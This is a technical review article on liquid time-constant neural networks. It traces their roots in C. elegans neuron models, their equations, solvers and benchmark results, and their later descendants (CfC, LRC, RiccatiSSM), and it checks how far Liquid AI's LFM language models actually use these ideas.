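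The equation is the one from the 1996 tap-withdrawal model with its terms regrouped, so the neurons in that model already had liquid time constants. Hasani and colleagues cite the model together with work on the leech and on *Ascaris*, a parasitic roundworm. They contributed the name, the mathematical analysis and, in later work, gradient-based training and the use of such networks as general-purpose learners. An LTC network can also use the worm model's neuron equation without its wiring. The thesis describes networks of this kind in which every neuron can connect to every other.

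### Bounds on the time constant and the state

Because $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, the time constant of a neuron with several chemical synapses must stay in the range

$$\frac{C}{G+\sum_j w_j}\;\le\;\tau_{sys}\;\le\;\frac{C}{G}$$

In the worked example, this range is 0.1 to 1. Gap junctions add their conductances to both denominators, which shortens the time constant by an amount independent of the input.

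With only chemical synapses, a neuron's state is also bounded. If it starts between the lowest and highest of the neuron's leak and reversal potentials, it stays there, because every current at the top of that range is zero or pulls the voltage down, and every current at the bottom is zero or pulls it up. Even an extreme sensor reading that fully opens a synapse therefore cannot make the state grow without limit.

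### What the universality theorem proves

Hasani and colleagues also proved that LTC networks are universal approximators. Suppose that a smooth system with $n$ variables follows $dx/dt=F(x)$. For any duration $T$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is an LTC network with suitable starting values whose $n$ outputs $u(t)$ satisfy

$$\max_{0\le t\le T}|x(t)-u(t)|<\varepsilon$$

The theorem covers finite trajectories of systems without external input, whereas controllers and forecasters are useful because they respond to input. It sets no limit on the number of neurons, although the paper's abstract mentions approximation "with a small number of computational units". It also does not show that training will find the right parameters.

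The proof makes little use of the liquid property. It uses a very large time constant and requires $\tau W\ll1$, where $W$ is the scale of the synaptic weights. The time constant can then vary only between $\tau/(1+\tau W)$ and $\tau$, or by about 1% if $\tau W$ is 0.01. The rest of the proof follows the steps Funahashi and Nakamura used for CT-RNNs in 1993.

LTC networks are universal because they can approximate, as closely as one likes, CT-RNNs, which are themselves universal. If a synapse's conductance $w$ shrinks while its reversal potential $E$ grows, so that $wE$ stays constant, the neuron's voltage $V$ becomes negligible beside $E$. The current $w\sigma(E-V)$ then approaches $wE\sigma$, which is the input to a CT-RNN neuron. The theorem shows that making the time constant variable does not reduce what the network can approximate, but only experiments can show whether it helps.

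### One LTC neuron against ten ordinary ones

Hasani looked for such an advantage by feeding a cosine wave to a single LTC neuron and recording its distorted, asymmetric output. CT-RNNs of different sizes then learned to produce the same output from the same wave.

| CT-RNN neurons | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0102 |
| 2 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.0067 |
| 6 | 0.0035 |
| 8 | 0.00058 |
| 10 | 0.000255 |

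Hasani concludes that a CT-RNN needs at least ten neurons to match one LTC neuron. In two repeats with other LTC outputs, the ten-neuron CT-RNNs had errors of 0.0009 and 0.00046. But the error falls steadily as neurons are added, and Hasani does not define how small it must be to count as a match.

The target was also the LTC neuron's own output, so its error was zero by definition. The experiment shows that an LTC neuron can produce shapes that a few CT-RNN neurons cannot easily copy. It doesn't show that such shapes are common in real data, and there is no reverse test in which LTC neurons imitate a CT-RNN.

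### Solving the equation and training the network

A computer has to advance the equation in small time steps. The simplest method, explicit Euler, multiplies the current slope by the step length and adds the result to the state. This can fail badly when some neurons react much faster than others, a problem called stiffness. In the worked example with $\sigma=1$ and a step of 0.25, the state should rise smoothly to 0.9, but explicit Euler gives 0, 2.25, −1.13, 3.94 and so on, with the swings growing at each step.

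The thesis introduces a hybrid solver, which later papers call the fused solver. It uses the *next* state wherever the state appears linearly and the current state inside the sigmoid. For a neuron with a leak potential of zero, writing $f$ for $(w/C)\sigma$, this gives

$$V_{next}=V+\Delta\left[-\left(\frac{1}{\tau}+f\right)V_{next}+fE\right]$$

and solving for $V_{next}$ gives

$$V_{next}=\frac{V+\Delta\,fE}{1+\Delta\,(1/\tau+f)}$$

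With the same step of 0.25, the state now moves through 0.64, 0.83 and 0.88 towards 0.9. *Liquid Neural Network Models for Natural Gas Spot Price Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) still uses this update for its LTC network, with six solver steps for each data point.

Each update consists of arithmetic and a smooth sigmoid, so a program can treat the sequence of updates as the layers of a deep network. Backpropagation through time runs the network forward, measures the error, and works backwards with the chain rule to calculate how each parameter affected the error. Unlike the random search used to train the earlier controllers, these gradients show which way to adjust every parameter at once, which makes larger networks practical to train.

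The adjoint method was another way to compute the gradients. It recovers earlier states by solving equations backwards in time, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the sequence. But small errors accumulate in the recovered states. The group instead stored every intermediate state, which uses more memory but keeps the gradients accurate.

### The AAAI 2021 benchmarks

The best-known account of the network appeared in 2021 at AAAI, a major AI conference. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, give a more general equation:

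$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\left[\frac{1}{\tau}+f(x,I,t,\theta)\right]x+f(x,I,t,\theta)\,A$$

Here $I$ is the input, $\theta$ stands for the trainable parameters, and $A$ replaces the reversal potential. The function $f$ can be any neural network, and the leak potential is now zero.

The bounds are not guaranteed for every choice of $f$, because their proofs assume a sigmoid. The paper also gives tanh as a possible choice, and tanh can be negative. If $\tau=2$ and $f=-0.9$, the bracket equals −0.4, and the state grows exponentially for as long as $f$ keeps that value.

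The benchmark networks probably still used the biological version of the model. According to Hasani and colleagues, an LTC layer of $k$ neurons has $4k^2+3k$ parameters. This matches the model in the thesis, which has four parameters for each synapse (strength, steepness, midpoint and reversal potential) and three for each neuron (capacitance, leak conductance and leak potential).

Every network in the tests had 32 neurons. At that size, the LTC network has 4,192 parameters by the paper's formulas, the LSTM 4,224 and the CT-RNN 1,088. A neural ODE is a network that computes the state's rate of change directly, without a separate leak term, and a CT-GRU is a continuous-time network with gates. The table shows averages over five runs. Higher is better for accuracy and the F1 score, which balances missed detections against false alarms.

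| Task | LSTM | CT-RNN | Neural ODE | CT-GRU | LTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures (accuracy, %) | 64.57 | 59.01 | 46.97 | 68.31 | 69.55 |
| Room occupancy (accuracy, %) | 93.18 | 94.54 | 90.15 | 91.44 | 94.63 |
| Activity from phone sensors (accuracy, %) | 95.85 | 95.73 | 97.26 | 96.16 | 95.67 |
| Handwritten digits, row by row (accuracy, %) | 98.41 | 96.73 | 97.61 | 98.27 | 97.57 |
| Road traffic (squared error) | 0.169 | 0.224 | 1.512 | 0.389 | 0.099 |
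| Household power (squared error) | 0.628 | 0.742 | 1.254 | 0.586 | 0.642 |
| Ozone days (F1 score) | 0.284 | 0.236 | 0.168 | 0.260 | 0.302 |

The LTC network came first on four of the seven tasks, but only its lead on traffic was clearly larger than the variation between runs. The LSTM did best on handwritten digits, the CT-GRU on household power, and the neural ODE on phone-sensor activity, where the LTC network came last. On occupancy the LTC network led by 0.09 percentage points. The thesis gives the same LSTM and CT-RNN scores, but there the LTC network had scored 94.47%, just behind the CT-RNN.

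The data split also raises doubts about the results. For gestures, traffic and ozone, Hasani and colleagues cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 32 steps and divided the windows at random between training and testing. They call the sets "non-overlapping", which may only mean that no window is in two sets. If so, many test windows share data with training windows. All five models would have benefited from this overlap, but their scores would be a weaker measure of performance on new recordings. Every LTC win came from these three tasks, except the near-tie on occupancy.

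Further tests in the same paper also favored the LTC network:

- On a second activity dataset, recorded with body-worn sensors, it scored 85.48% against 85.27% for the CT-GRU.
- In another version of that test it reached 88.2%, against 84.6% for the best competitor. The competitors' scores came from an earlier paper, and the LTC network received the data in a different format.
- When predicting the motion of the simulated Half-Cheetah, it had a mean squared error of 2.308, against 2.500 for the LSTM. This is one of its more convincing wins, because the gap is larger than the spread between runs.

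### Is the LTC network more expressive?

Hasani and colleagues use a measure called trajectory length to claim "superior expressivity" for LTC networks. They fed a circular signal to networks with random weights, reduced the neurons' activity to its two main components and measured the length of the path it traced. LTC networks produced longer and more complicated paths than CT-RNNs and neural ODEs, except in multi-layer networks with certain activation functions.

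The paper also derives a lower bound on the expected path length for each type of network. The LTC bound is higher, but this does not prove that the LTC path is longer. A long path in an untrained network also does not mean that the network will learn better.

*Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a review, instead places LTC networks between CT-RNNs with fixed time constants and neural ODEs. A neural ODE can use any function for its rate of change, including the right-hand side of the LTC equation, so neural ODEs as a class can do everything that LTC networks can. The other ranking uses trajectory length, which compares typical random members of each class. The more restricted LTC form may still be easier to train, which is a more useful claim but needs evidence from benchmarks.

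The thesis includes a more speculative test of generalization, in which Hasani trained networks to classify pairs of sine waves by frequency and then tested them on frequencies outside the training range. The LTC networks extended the class boundary symmetrically, as Hasani thought a person would. But he chose the networks he shows from ten runs per setting, and a symmetrical boundary is not the only one consistent with the training data. The LTC networks also needed up to 50,000 training steps, compared with about 1,000 for the larger LSTMs.

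### Known limits and later comparisons

Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that LTC networks are slower than neural ODEs, use more memory, and depend heavily on the solver for their performance. The networks also suffer from vanishing gradients, so they "would not be the obvious choice for learning long-term dependencies". In the worked example, for instance, if the synapse stays fully open for one time unit, any earlier difference in the neuron's state shrinks by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the gradient through that state shrinks with it.

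Later comparisons add less independent evidence than you would expect from their number. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) compares liquid and recurrent networks, but its accuracy figures for LTC networks come from the AAAI paper. It too lists stiffness and the need for a solver as drawbacks.

*EMMA* (2026) provides new measurements. Its method uses an LTC network as a component and estimates physical quantities, such as a rover's dimensions, from recorded data.

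| System | LTC error | Neural ODE error | CT-GRU error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, with control input | 9.3% | 34.1% | 14.1% |
| Pendulum, no input | 5.2% | 15.0% | 8.6% |

The paper concludes that input-dependent time constants are critical when an outside force drives the system, but its results support this only weakly. The CT-GRU's error is about one and a half times the LTC network's on the rover, and slightly more than that on the pendulum, which has no input. The LTC network did best in both cases, so something other than its response to input may explain its lead. These comparisons also rely on averages over just three quantities each.

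None of these experiments isolates the effect of the liquid time constant. Comparing the LTC network with a CT-RNN a quarter of its size mixes that effect with the effect of extra parameters. A direct test would keep all the parameters of the LTC network and replace only the factor $(E-V)$ with $E$, which would fix the time constant.

### Older networks with variable time constants

Input-dependent time constants are much older than the LTC network. In the early 1970s Stephen Grossberg studied "shunting" models of neurons, in which excitatory input $e$ and inhibitory input $i$ pull the state towards an upper limit $B$ and a lower limit $-D$:

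$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-ax+(B-x)\,e-(x+D)\,i$$

The time constant is $1/(a+e+i)$. Without inhibition, the equation is the same as that of an LTC neuron with a leak potential of zero. Both equations describe a membrane whose conductance changes. Hasani also notes a similarity to dynamic causal models, which neuroscientists have used since 2003 to analyze brain scans. In these models too, inputs can change how quickly a state decays.

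Gated recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, reached a similar mechanism from engineering. *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (2018), by Tallec and Ollivier, starts from a network that should cope with signals that speed up and slow down. Such a network needs a learned, time-dependent update rate in place of a fixed one, and that rate turns out to be a gate. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) writes the idea as a differential equation, which in simplified notation is

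$$\frac{dx}{dt}=g(t)\,(\phi-x)$$

Here $\phi$ is the target computed from the input and the current state, and the gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1. The time constant is $1/g$, and each neuron can have its own gate. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) likewise finds that a gated network's forgetting time is inversely proportional to its gate value. It traces the use of separate gates for each neuron to Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 work.

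The LTC equation fits the same pattern, with $1/\tau_{sys}$ as the gate and $V_\infty$ as the target. But a gated network can set its speed and its target separately, whereas a synapse sets both at once. In the worked example, the neuron can't approach 0.9 slowly, because a resting state of 0.9 always comes with a time constant of 0.1. A gate can also hold a value for a long time by closing almost completely. An LTC neuron leaks at the rate $1/\tau$ even when all its synapses are closed, so it can hold a value for long only if $\tau$ is large or other neurons keep it active.

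## From the driving network to Liquid AI's models

An LTC neuron loses information quickly. This is a handicap on long sequences but matters less in lane keeping, where a driver mostly needs to see the road ahead. In 2020 Lechner, Hasani, Alexander Amini, Thomas Henzinger, Rus and Grosu published an LTC network for this task in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and called it a neural circuit policy (NCP). Hasani's thesis contains an earlier version of the study.

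### Steering a car with 19 neurons

Each camera image passes through a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over the picture and condenses it to 32 numbers. An LTC network then turns these numbers into the curvature of the path the car should follow, and a formula converts the curvature into a steering angle. The team trained both networks together to imitate a human driver.

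The LTC network has the same four layers as the worm's circuit. Its 32 sensory neurons only pass on the numbers from the front end, so the usual count of 19 neurons includes only the 12 interneurons, six command neurons and one motor neuron. AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) reports 253 synapses.

The individual connections do not come from the worm. Hasani gives a procedure that draws them at random:

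1. Each sensory neuron sends a set number of synapses to randomly chosen interneurons, and each interneuron does the same to command neurons.
2. Any neuron that has received no synapse gets as many as the average neuron in its layer, from random senders.
3. Random pairs of command neurons receive connections, which create feedback.
4. The motor neuron takes its input from randomly chosen command neurons.

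Each synapse has an equal chance of starting out excitatory or inhibitory.

The "19 neurons" also leave out the front end, which has 180 filters and nearly all of the system's parameters:

| System | Front end | Control network | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP, 19 neurons | 79,420 | 1,065 | 80,485 |
| CT-RNN, 64 neurons | 79,420 | 6,273 | 85,693 |
| LSTM, 64 neurons | 79,420 | 24,897 | 104,317 |
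| Feedforward convolutional network | – | – | 5,068,900 |

Lechner gave AIhub a rounded total of 75,000. The NCP's control network is 23 times smaller than the LSTM's, but the whole system is only 23% smaller. The feedforward network is large mainly because it feeds its image features into a layer of 1,000 neurons.

### How well it drove

The team first tested the networks on about five hours of recorded driving around Boston. They split the recordings into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used once for testing. The table shows average squared errors.

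| Network | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 neurons | 0.19 | 3.17 |
| NCP | 0.43 | 3.22 |
| LSTM, 19 neurons | 0.16 | 3.38 |
| CT-RNN, 64 neurons | 0.23 | 3.43 |
| CT-RNN, 19 neurons | 0.44 | 3.62 |
| Feedforward convolutional network | 1.41 | 4.28 |
| LTC neurons, fully connected | 2.41 | 5.18 |
| LTC neurons, randomly wired | 2.12 | 5.19 |

The test errors varied so much between the ten parts, with standard deviations of about 4, that the top five networks are practically tied. The networks in the last two rows use the same 19 LTC neurons as the NCP but without its layers. Both did much worse and fitted even the training data badly. Their training errors also varied widely, so some runs probably failed to train properly.

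This is better evidence for the layered layout than the random circuits in the pole-balancing study gave. It isn't evidence for the worm's particular connections, since the NCP's connections are random within the layers. Hasani tuned the training settings informally and found that the NCP worked best with different learning rates for its two parts. Other settings might have suited the other two layouts better.

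For the road tests, the team recorded 94 minutes of driving on a private track and trained new networks on the recordings. A Toyota Prius then drove laps at 16 km/h, with a person steering it back whenever it left the road. In some laps, the researchers added random noise to the camera images, with a standard deviation of up to 0.55 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

Hasani reports that the NCP kept the car on the road under noise better than the other networks, even though its validation error on the track recordings was 5.09, compared with 3.70 for the LSTM and 4.62 for the CT-RNN. Low error on recordings is evidently a poor predictor of how well a network drives, because on the road each steering decision changes the camera's next image.

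The noise result is based on only two or three laps per network at each noise level. The NCP's front end also had a learning rate of 0.000025 during training, 20 times lower than that of the other networks' front ends. Because the front end receives the noisy image, this difference may explain some of the NCP's robustness.

The same problem affects the evidence on interpretability. Hasani mapped the image regions that influenced each network and found that they were at the road's horizon for the NCP and mostly at the roadsides for the LSTM. The maps come from the convolutional layers, not from the 19 neurons. For the neurons themselves, he found that a single pattern of joint activity accounted for 92% of the variation in the NCP, compared with 60% in the CT-RNN and 51% in the LSTM. The CT-RNN and LSTM had 64 neurons each, which leaves more room for variation. Size can't be the whole explanation,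 though, since the figure for the much larger feedforward network was 83%.

Hasani argues that short memory was an advantage here. The team trained the recurrent networks on clips of 16 frames, about half a second of driving. He suspected that an LSTM might learn accidental long-range patterns in the recordings. The LTC network's vanishing gradients would keep it from learning them.

### Replacing the solver

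The driving network's one flaw was that it "was really slow," Lechner told Quanta Magazine in *Researchers Discover a More Flexible Approach to Machine Learning*. Each camera frame required six solver steps, and each step needed the result of the one before. For a 16-frame clip, training had to send gradients back through 96 steps in sequence.

Some differential equations have a formula for the state at any later time, which makes the steps unnecessary. If the synaptic term $f$ stays constant, the LTC equation is one of them:

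$$x(t)=x_\infty+(x_0-x_\infty)\,e^{-(1/\tau+f)\,t}$$

In the earlier example, a neuron starts at 0 and approaches 0.9 with a time constant of 0.1. The formula gives 0.83 at $t=0.25$ in one calculation. One step of the fused solver gives 0.64, and getting closer to 0.83 takes more steps.

In real use the input changes, and the exponent then contains the integral of $f$ over time, which has no general formula. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, derived an approximation with a bound on its error. The network they built from it, called CfC, computes

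$$x(t)=\sigma(-f\,t)\odot g+\left[1-\sigma(-f\,t)\right]\odot h$$

Here $f$, $g$ and $h$ are small neural networks that take the input and the previous state, $t$ is the time since the last update, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. At $t=0$ the state is an equal mix of $g$ and $h$. If $f$ is positive, the state moves towards $h$ as time passes, and a larger $f$ makes it move faster.

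CfC keeps the liquid idea because the input still controls the speed. But the leak conductances and reversal potentials of the worm model are gone, and $g$ and $h$ can be any functions learned in training. The result looks much like a gated recurrent network with elapsed time added to the gate. The wiring had changed too. According to Quanta Magazine, every neuron in the latest network connected to every other, and the group hoped to return to the worm for a more selective wiring pattern.

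Hasani and colleagues found CfC 10 to 100,000 times faster in training and use than networks that need a differential-equation solver. LSTMs don't need such a solver, so these figures don't show that CfC is faster than an LSTM. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* describes CfC as matching the accuracy of LTC networks with much less computation, while *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* lists its approximation error as a weakness.

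### From Vienna to MIT

Grosu and Rus discussed the worm research during a run, and Rus became the second adviser on Hasani's thesis. Hasani divided his time between TU Wien and MIT. Lechner moved to IST Austria, a research institute near Vienna where Henzinger worked, and later joined Hasani at MIT. In 2023 Hasani, Lechner, Amini and Rus founded Liquid AI in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Grosu was not one of the founders.

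The work behind liquid neural networks began before 2020 and involved researchers in Vienna as well as at MIT, although Quanta Magazine credits the invention to a team led by "two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology" in that year. The 2017 pole-balancing paper came from Vienna, without MIT co-authors. The 2018 paper that named LTC networks was joint work by five authors, including Amini and Rus from MIT. Hasani submitted his thesis to TU Wien in April 2020. The driving study was also joint work, with authors from TU Wien, IST Austria and MIT and recordings from Boston. CfC is the first major step without Grosu as an author.

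The equations and the first controllers came from Vienna, the LTC network from a collaboration between Vienna and MIT, and CfC mostly from the group around Rus, so it is wrong to call the whole idea an MIT invention. On its website, Liquid AI writes "We invented liquid neural networks", correctly dates the work to 2016 to 2020 and cites the TU Wien thesis. The founders did contribute to the work, but "we" leaves out Grosu.

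Some popular descriptions of how the networks operate are also inaccurate. In the thesis version, the driving network received 30 images per second and took six equal solver steps for each, whatever the road looked like, whereas Rus told Quanta Magazine that the model "can sample more frequently", for instance on a twisty road. Hasani chose fixed steps because a car's controller must always finish its calculation in time. A liquid network's time constants change in response to input, but its equations and trained parameters do not, although Rus also said that the underlying equations can change. The LTC equation contains no randomness, so the Quanta article is wrong to call the exchange of signals between neurons "probabilistic".

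### What Liquid AI's language models compute

The company's main products are language models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Liquid AI's *Liquid Foundation Models* presented the first series as a "non-GPT architecture" that could beat transformers, the standard design for language models. The second generation, LFM2, came out in 2025, and its technical documentation is detailed enough to check for ideas from the worm research.

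Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an automated search for a design that would run well on phones and laptops. The search covered many kinds of layer, including CfC and Liquid-S4. Liquid-S4 is a simplified relative of the LTC network, made linear to handle long sequences efficiently. Engineers trained candidate models, scored them on more than 50 internal tests, and measured their speed and memory use on actual devices.

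The winning design used neither. Most of its layers are gated short convolutions, and the rest are attention layers, in which each token can draw on any earlier token. For a token at position $t$, a gated short convolution works as follows:

1. Compute three vectors, $B_t$, $C_t$ and $\tilde h_t$, from the layer's input at that position.
2. Multiply two of them entry by entry: $y_t=B_t\odot\tilde h_t$.
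3. Take a weighted sum over the latest three positions, with learned weights for each channel: $z_t=w_0y_t+w_1y_{t-1}+w_2y_{t-2}$.
4. Multiply by the other gate, $C_t\odot z_t$, and apply a final linear map.

The layer stores only its last two inputs and has no differential equation, time constant, or decaying state. Adding state-space or similar layers to this design did not improve overall quality and usually made the models slower or increased their memory use.

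The newest generation keeps the same basic operation. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (October 2026) describes a redesign that replaced some of the convolutions with sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 256 tokens.

| Model | Gated short convolutions | Sliding-window attention | Full attention | Positions per convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 22 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
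| LFM3-1.7B | 13 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The last model of LFM2.5, the generation in between, came out two weeks earlier and has 24 billion parameters. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) describes it as building on the corresponding LFM2 model. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, an outside account of a smaller LFM2.5 model, also finds attention and convolution layers in it.

None of the published designs contains an LTC neuron or worm-derived wiring. The layers form a simple stack, and their order comes from a search that optimized for quality, speed and memory use.

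Liquid AI nevertheless writes that LFM2 "draws inspiration from" LTC networks. It explains that an LTC network's input changes how far back its memory reaches, and that this inspired the models' "adaptive processing of local and global context". The resemblance is loose. Like the conductances of an LTC neuron, the gates $B$ and $C$ depend on the input, but they scale a signal and don't change how fast anything settles. They can shut out part of a convolution's three-position window but can't lengthen it. Together, the ten convolutions in LFM2-1.2B reach back only 20 tokens, and information from further back has to come through attention.

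The convolution layer has better documented roots in signal processing than in the worm research. The LFM2 report traces short convolutions with multiplicative gates through two earlier language-model designs, H3 and Hyena, and Liquid AI's website names its own team among Hyena's inventors, so the operation does come partly from the company's researchers. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* describes LFM2 as scaling up "liquid-inspired architectures", which is true only in a very loose sense of "inspired".

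In the search, Liquid AI tested descendants of its founding idea for its main product and chose something else. This doesn't prove that liquid networks are bad at language, because the company was looking for models that run fast on small devices, and it doesn't publish separate scores for CfC or Liquid-S4.

### Liquid neurons at TU Wien

Grosu's group kept working on the neuron model. In 2024, Mónika Farsang published *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* with Grosu, Lechner, Hasani and others. The paper treats the CT-RNN as a network with only electrical synapses and the LTC network as one with chemical synapses. The team found the chemical version more robust.

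That same year, Farsang, Sophie Neubauer and Grosu introduced the liquid-resistance liquid-capacitance (LRC) network. In an LRC neuron, the membrane's capacitance varies as well as its conductance. In simplified form,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\varepsilon\,(u-f\,x)$$

where $\varepsilon$, the inverse of the capacitance, depends on the input and the neuron's state, as do $f$ and $u$. If all three stay constant, the neuron settles at $u/f$ with a time constant of $1/(\varepsilon f)$. With $f=10$ and $u=9$ it settles at 0.9, and $\varepsilon$ can make it do so quickly (a time constant of 0.1 if $\varepsilon=1$) or slowly (1 if $\varepsilon=0.1$). An LTC synapse cannot do this. The change also damps the oscillations that can trouble LTC networks.

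Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, returned to lane keeping, this time in a simulator. All their networks had 19 fully connected neurons, so the worm-like layers were absent here too. For the standard LRC network, the correlation between each neuron's activity and the shape of the road averaged 0.645 in summer scenes and 0.766 in winter scenes, compared with 0.450 and 0.434 for an LSTM. The older LTC network averaged 0.666 and 0.662, so the variable capacitance helped only in winter, and the spread around all these averages was large. The LRC networks' attention maps also changed least when they added noise to the images. Like the group's earlier measure of interpretability, the correlations do not show what a neuron contributes to the steering.

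The group has also made liquid neurons fast enough for sequences of thousands of steps. State-space models, which include Liquid-S4, usually update their state with a rule of the form $x_t=a_tx_{t-1}+b_t$. Two consecutive updates are equivalent to one update of the same form, so a computer can combine neighboring pairs in parallel, then pairs of pairs, and cover the whole sequence in a few rounds. Liquid neurons' updates can't be combined this way because their rate depends on the state itself.

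LrcSSM, from 2025, gets around the problem by guessing the whole trajectory and correcting it repeatedly. To keep each correction cheap, it removes the direct connections between neurons in a layer. Farsang, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *Riccati State Space Models*, eliminated the repetition with a different equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\varepsilon\,(\alpha+\beta x+\gamma x^2)$$

The input sets all four coefficients. The squared term makes the neuron's rate depend on its state, which preserves the liquid property. If the input stays constant during a step, the exact update is a fraction, $x_t=(ax_{t-1}+b)/(cx_{t-1}+d)$, and applying two such updates in a row gives another fraction of the same form. The new model, RiccatiSSM, ran in 22–33% less time than LrcSSM. Grosu, Rus and Hasani, who lists both MIT and Liquid AI as affiliations, are among the paper's authors, so the Vienna group and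 the company's founders still work together.

The table gives accuracy in percent on six classification tasks. Mamba is a widely used state-space model, and LinOSS-IM is one built from oscillators.

| Task | Steps | Mamba | LinOSS-IM | LrcSSM | RiccatiSSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | 405 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 73.0 |
| Brain signals 1 | 896 | 80.7 | 87.8 | 85.2 | 87.4 |
| Brain signals 2 | 1,152 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 53.9 | 53.2 |
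| Ethanol level | 1,751 | 27.9 | 29.9 | 36.9 | 36.6 |
| Motor imagery | 3,000 | 47.7 | 60.0 | 58.6 | 59.6 |
| Worm movement | 17,984 | 70.9 | 95.0 | 90.6 | 83.9 |

Both liquid models beat Mamba on every task except heartbeat, but LinOSS-IM beats both of them on every task except ethanol. Many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. The last task is to distinguish normal *C. elegans* from mutants by the way they crawl.
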